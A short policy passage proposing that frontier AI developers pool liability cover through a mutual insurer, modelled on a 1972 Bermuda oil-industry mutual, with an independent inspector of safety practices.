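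Frontier developers could form a mutual insurer without the new legislation that compulsory insurance or a federal backstop would need. A group of oil companies founded one in Bermuda in 1972 because they could not buy enough cover for pollution and other large losses. If six developers each promised to pay $1 billion after an accident at any one of them, they would have $6 billion, or 20 times OpenAI's reported cover. Each would also want to know how safely the others ran their tests, but none would let a rival examine its security or unreleased models, so they would need an independent inspector.
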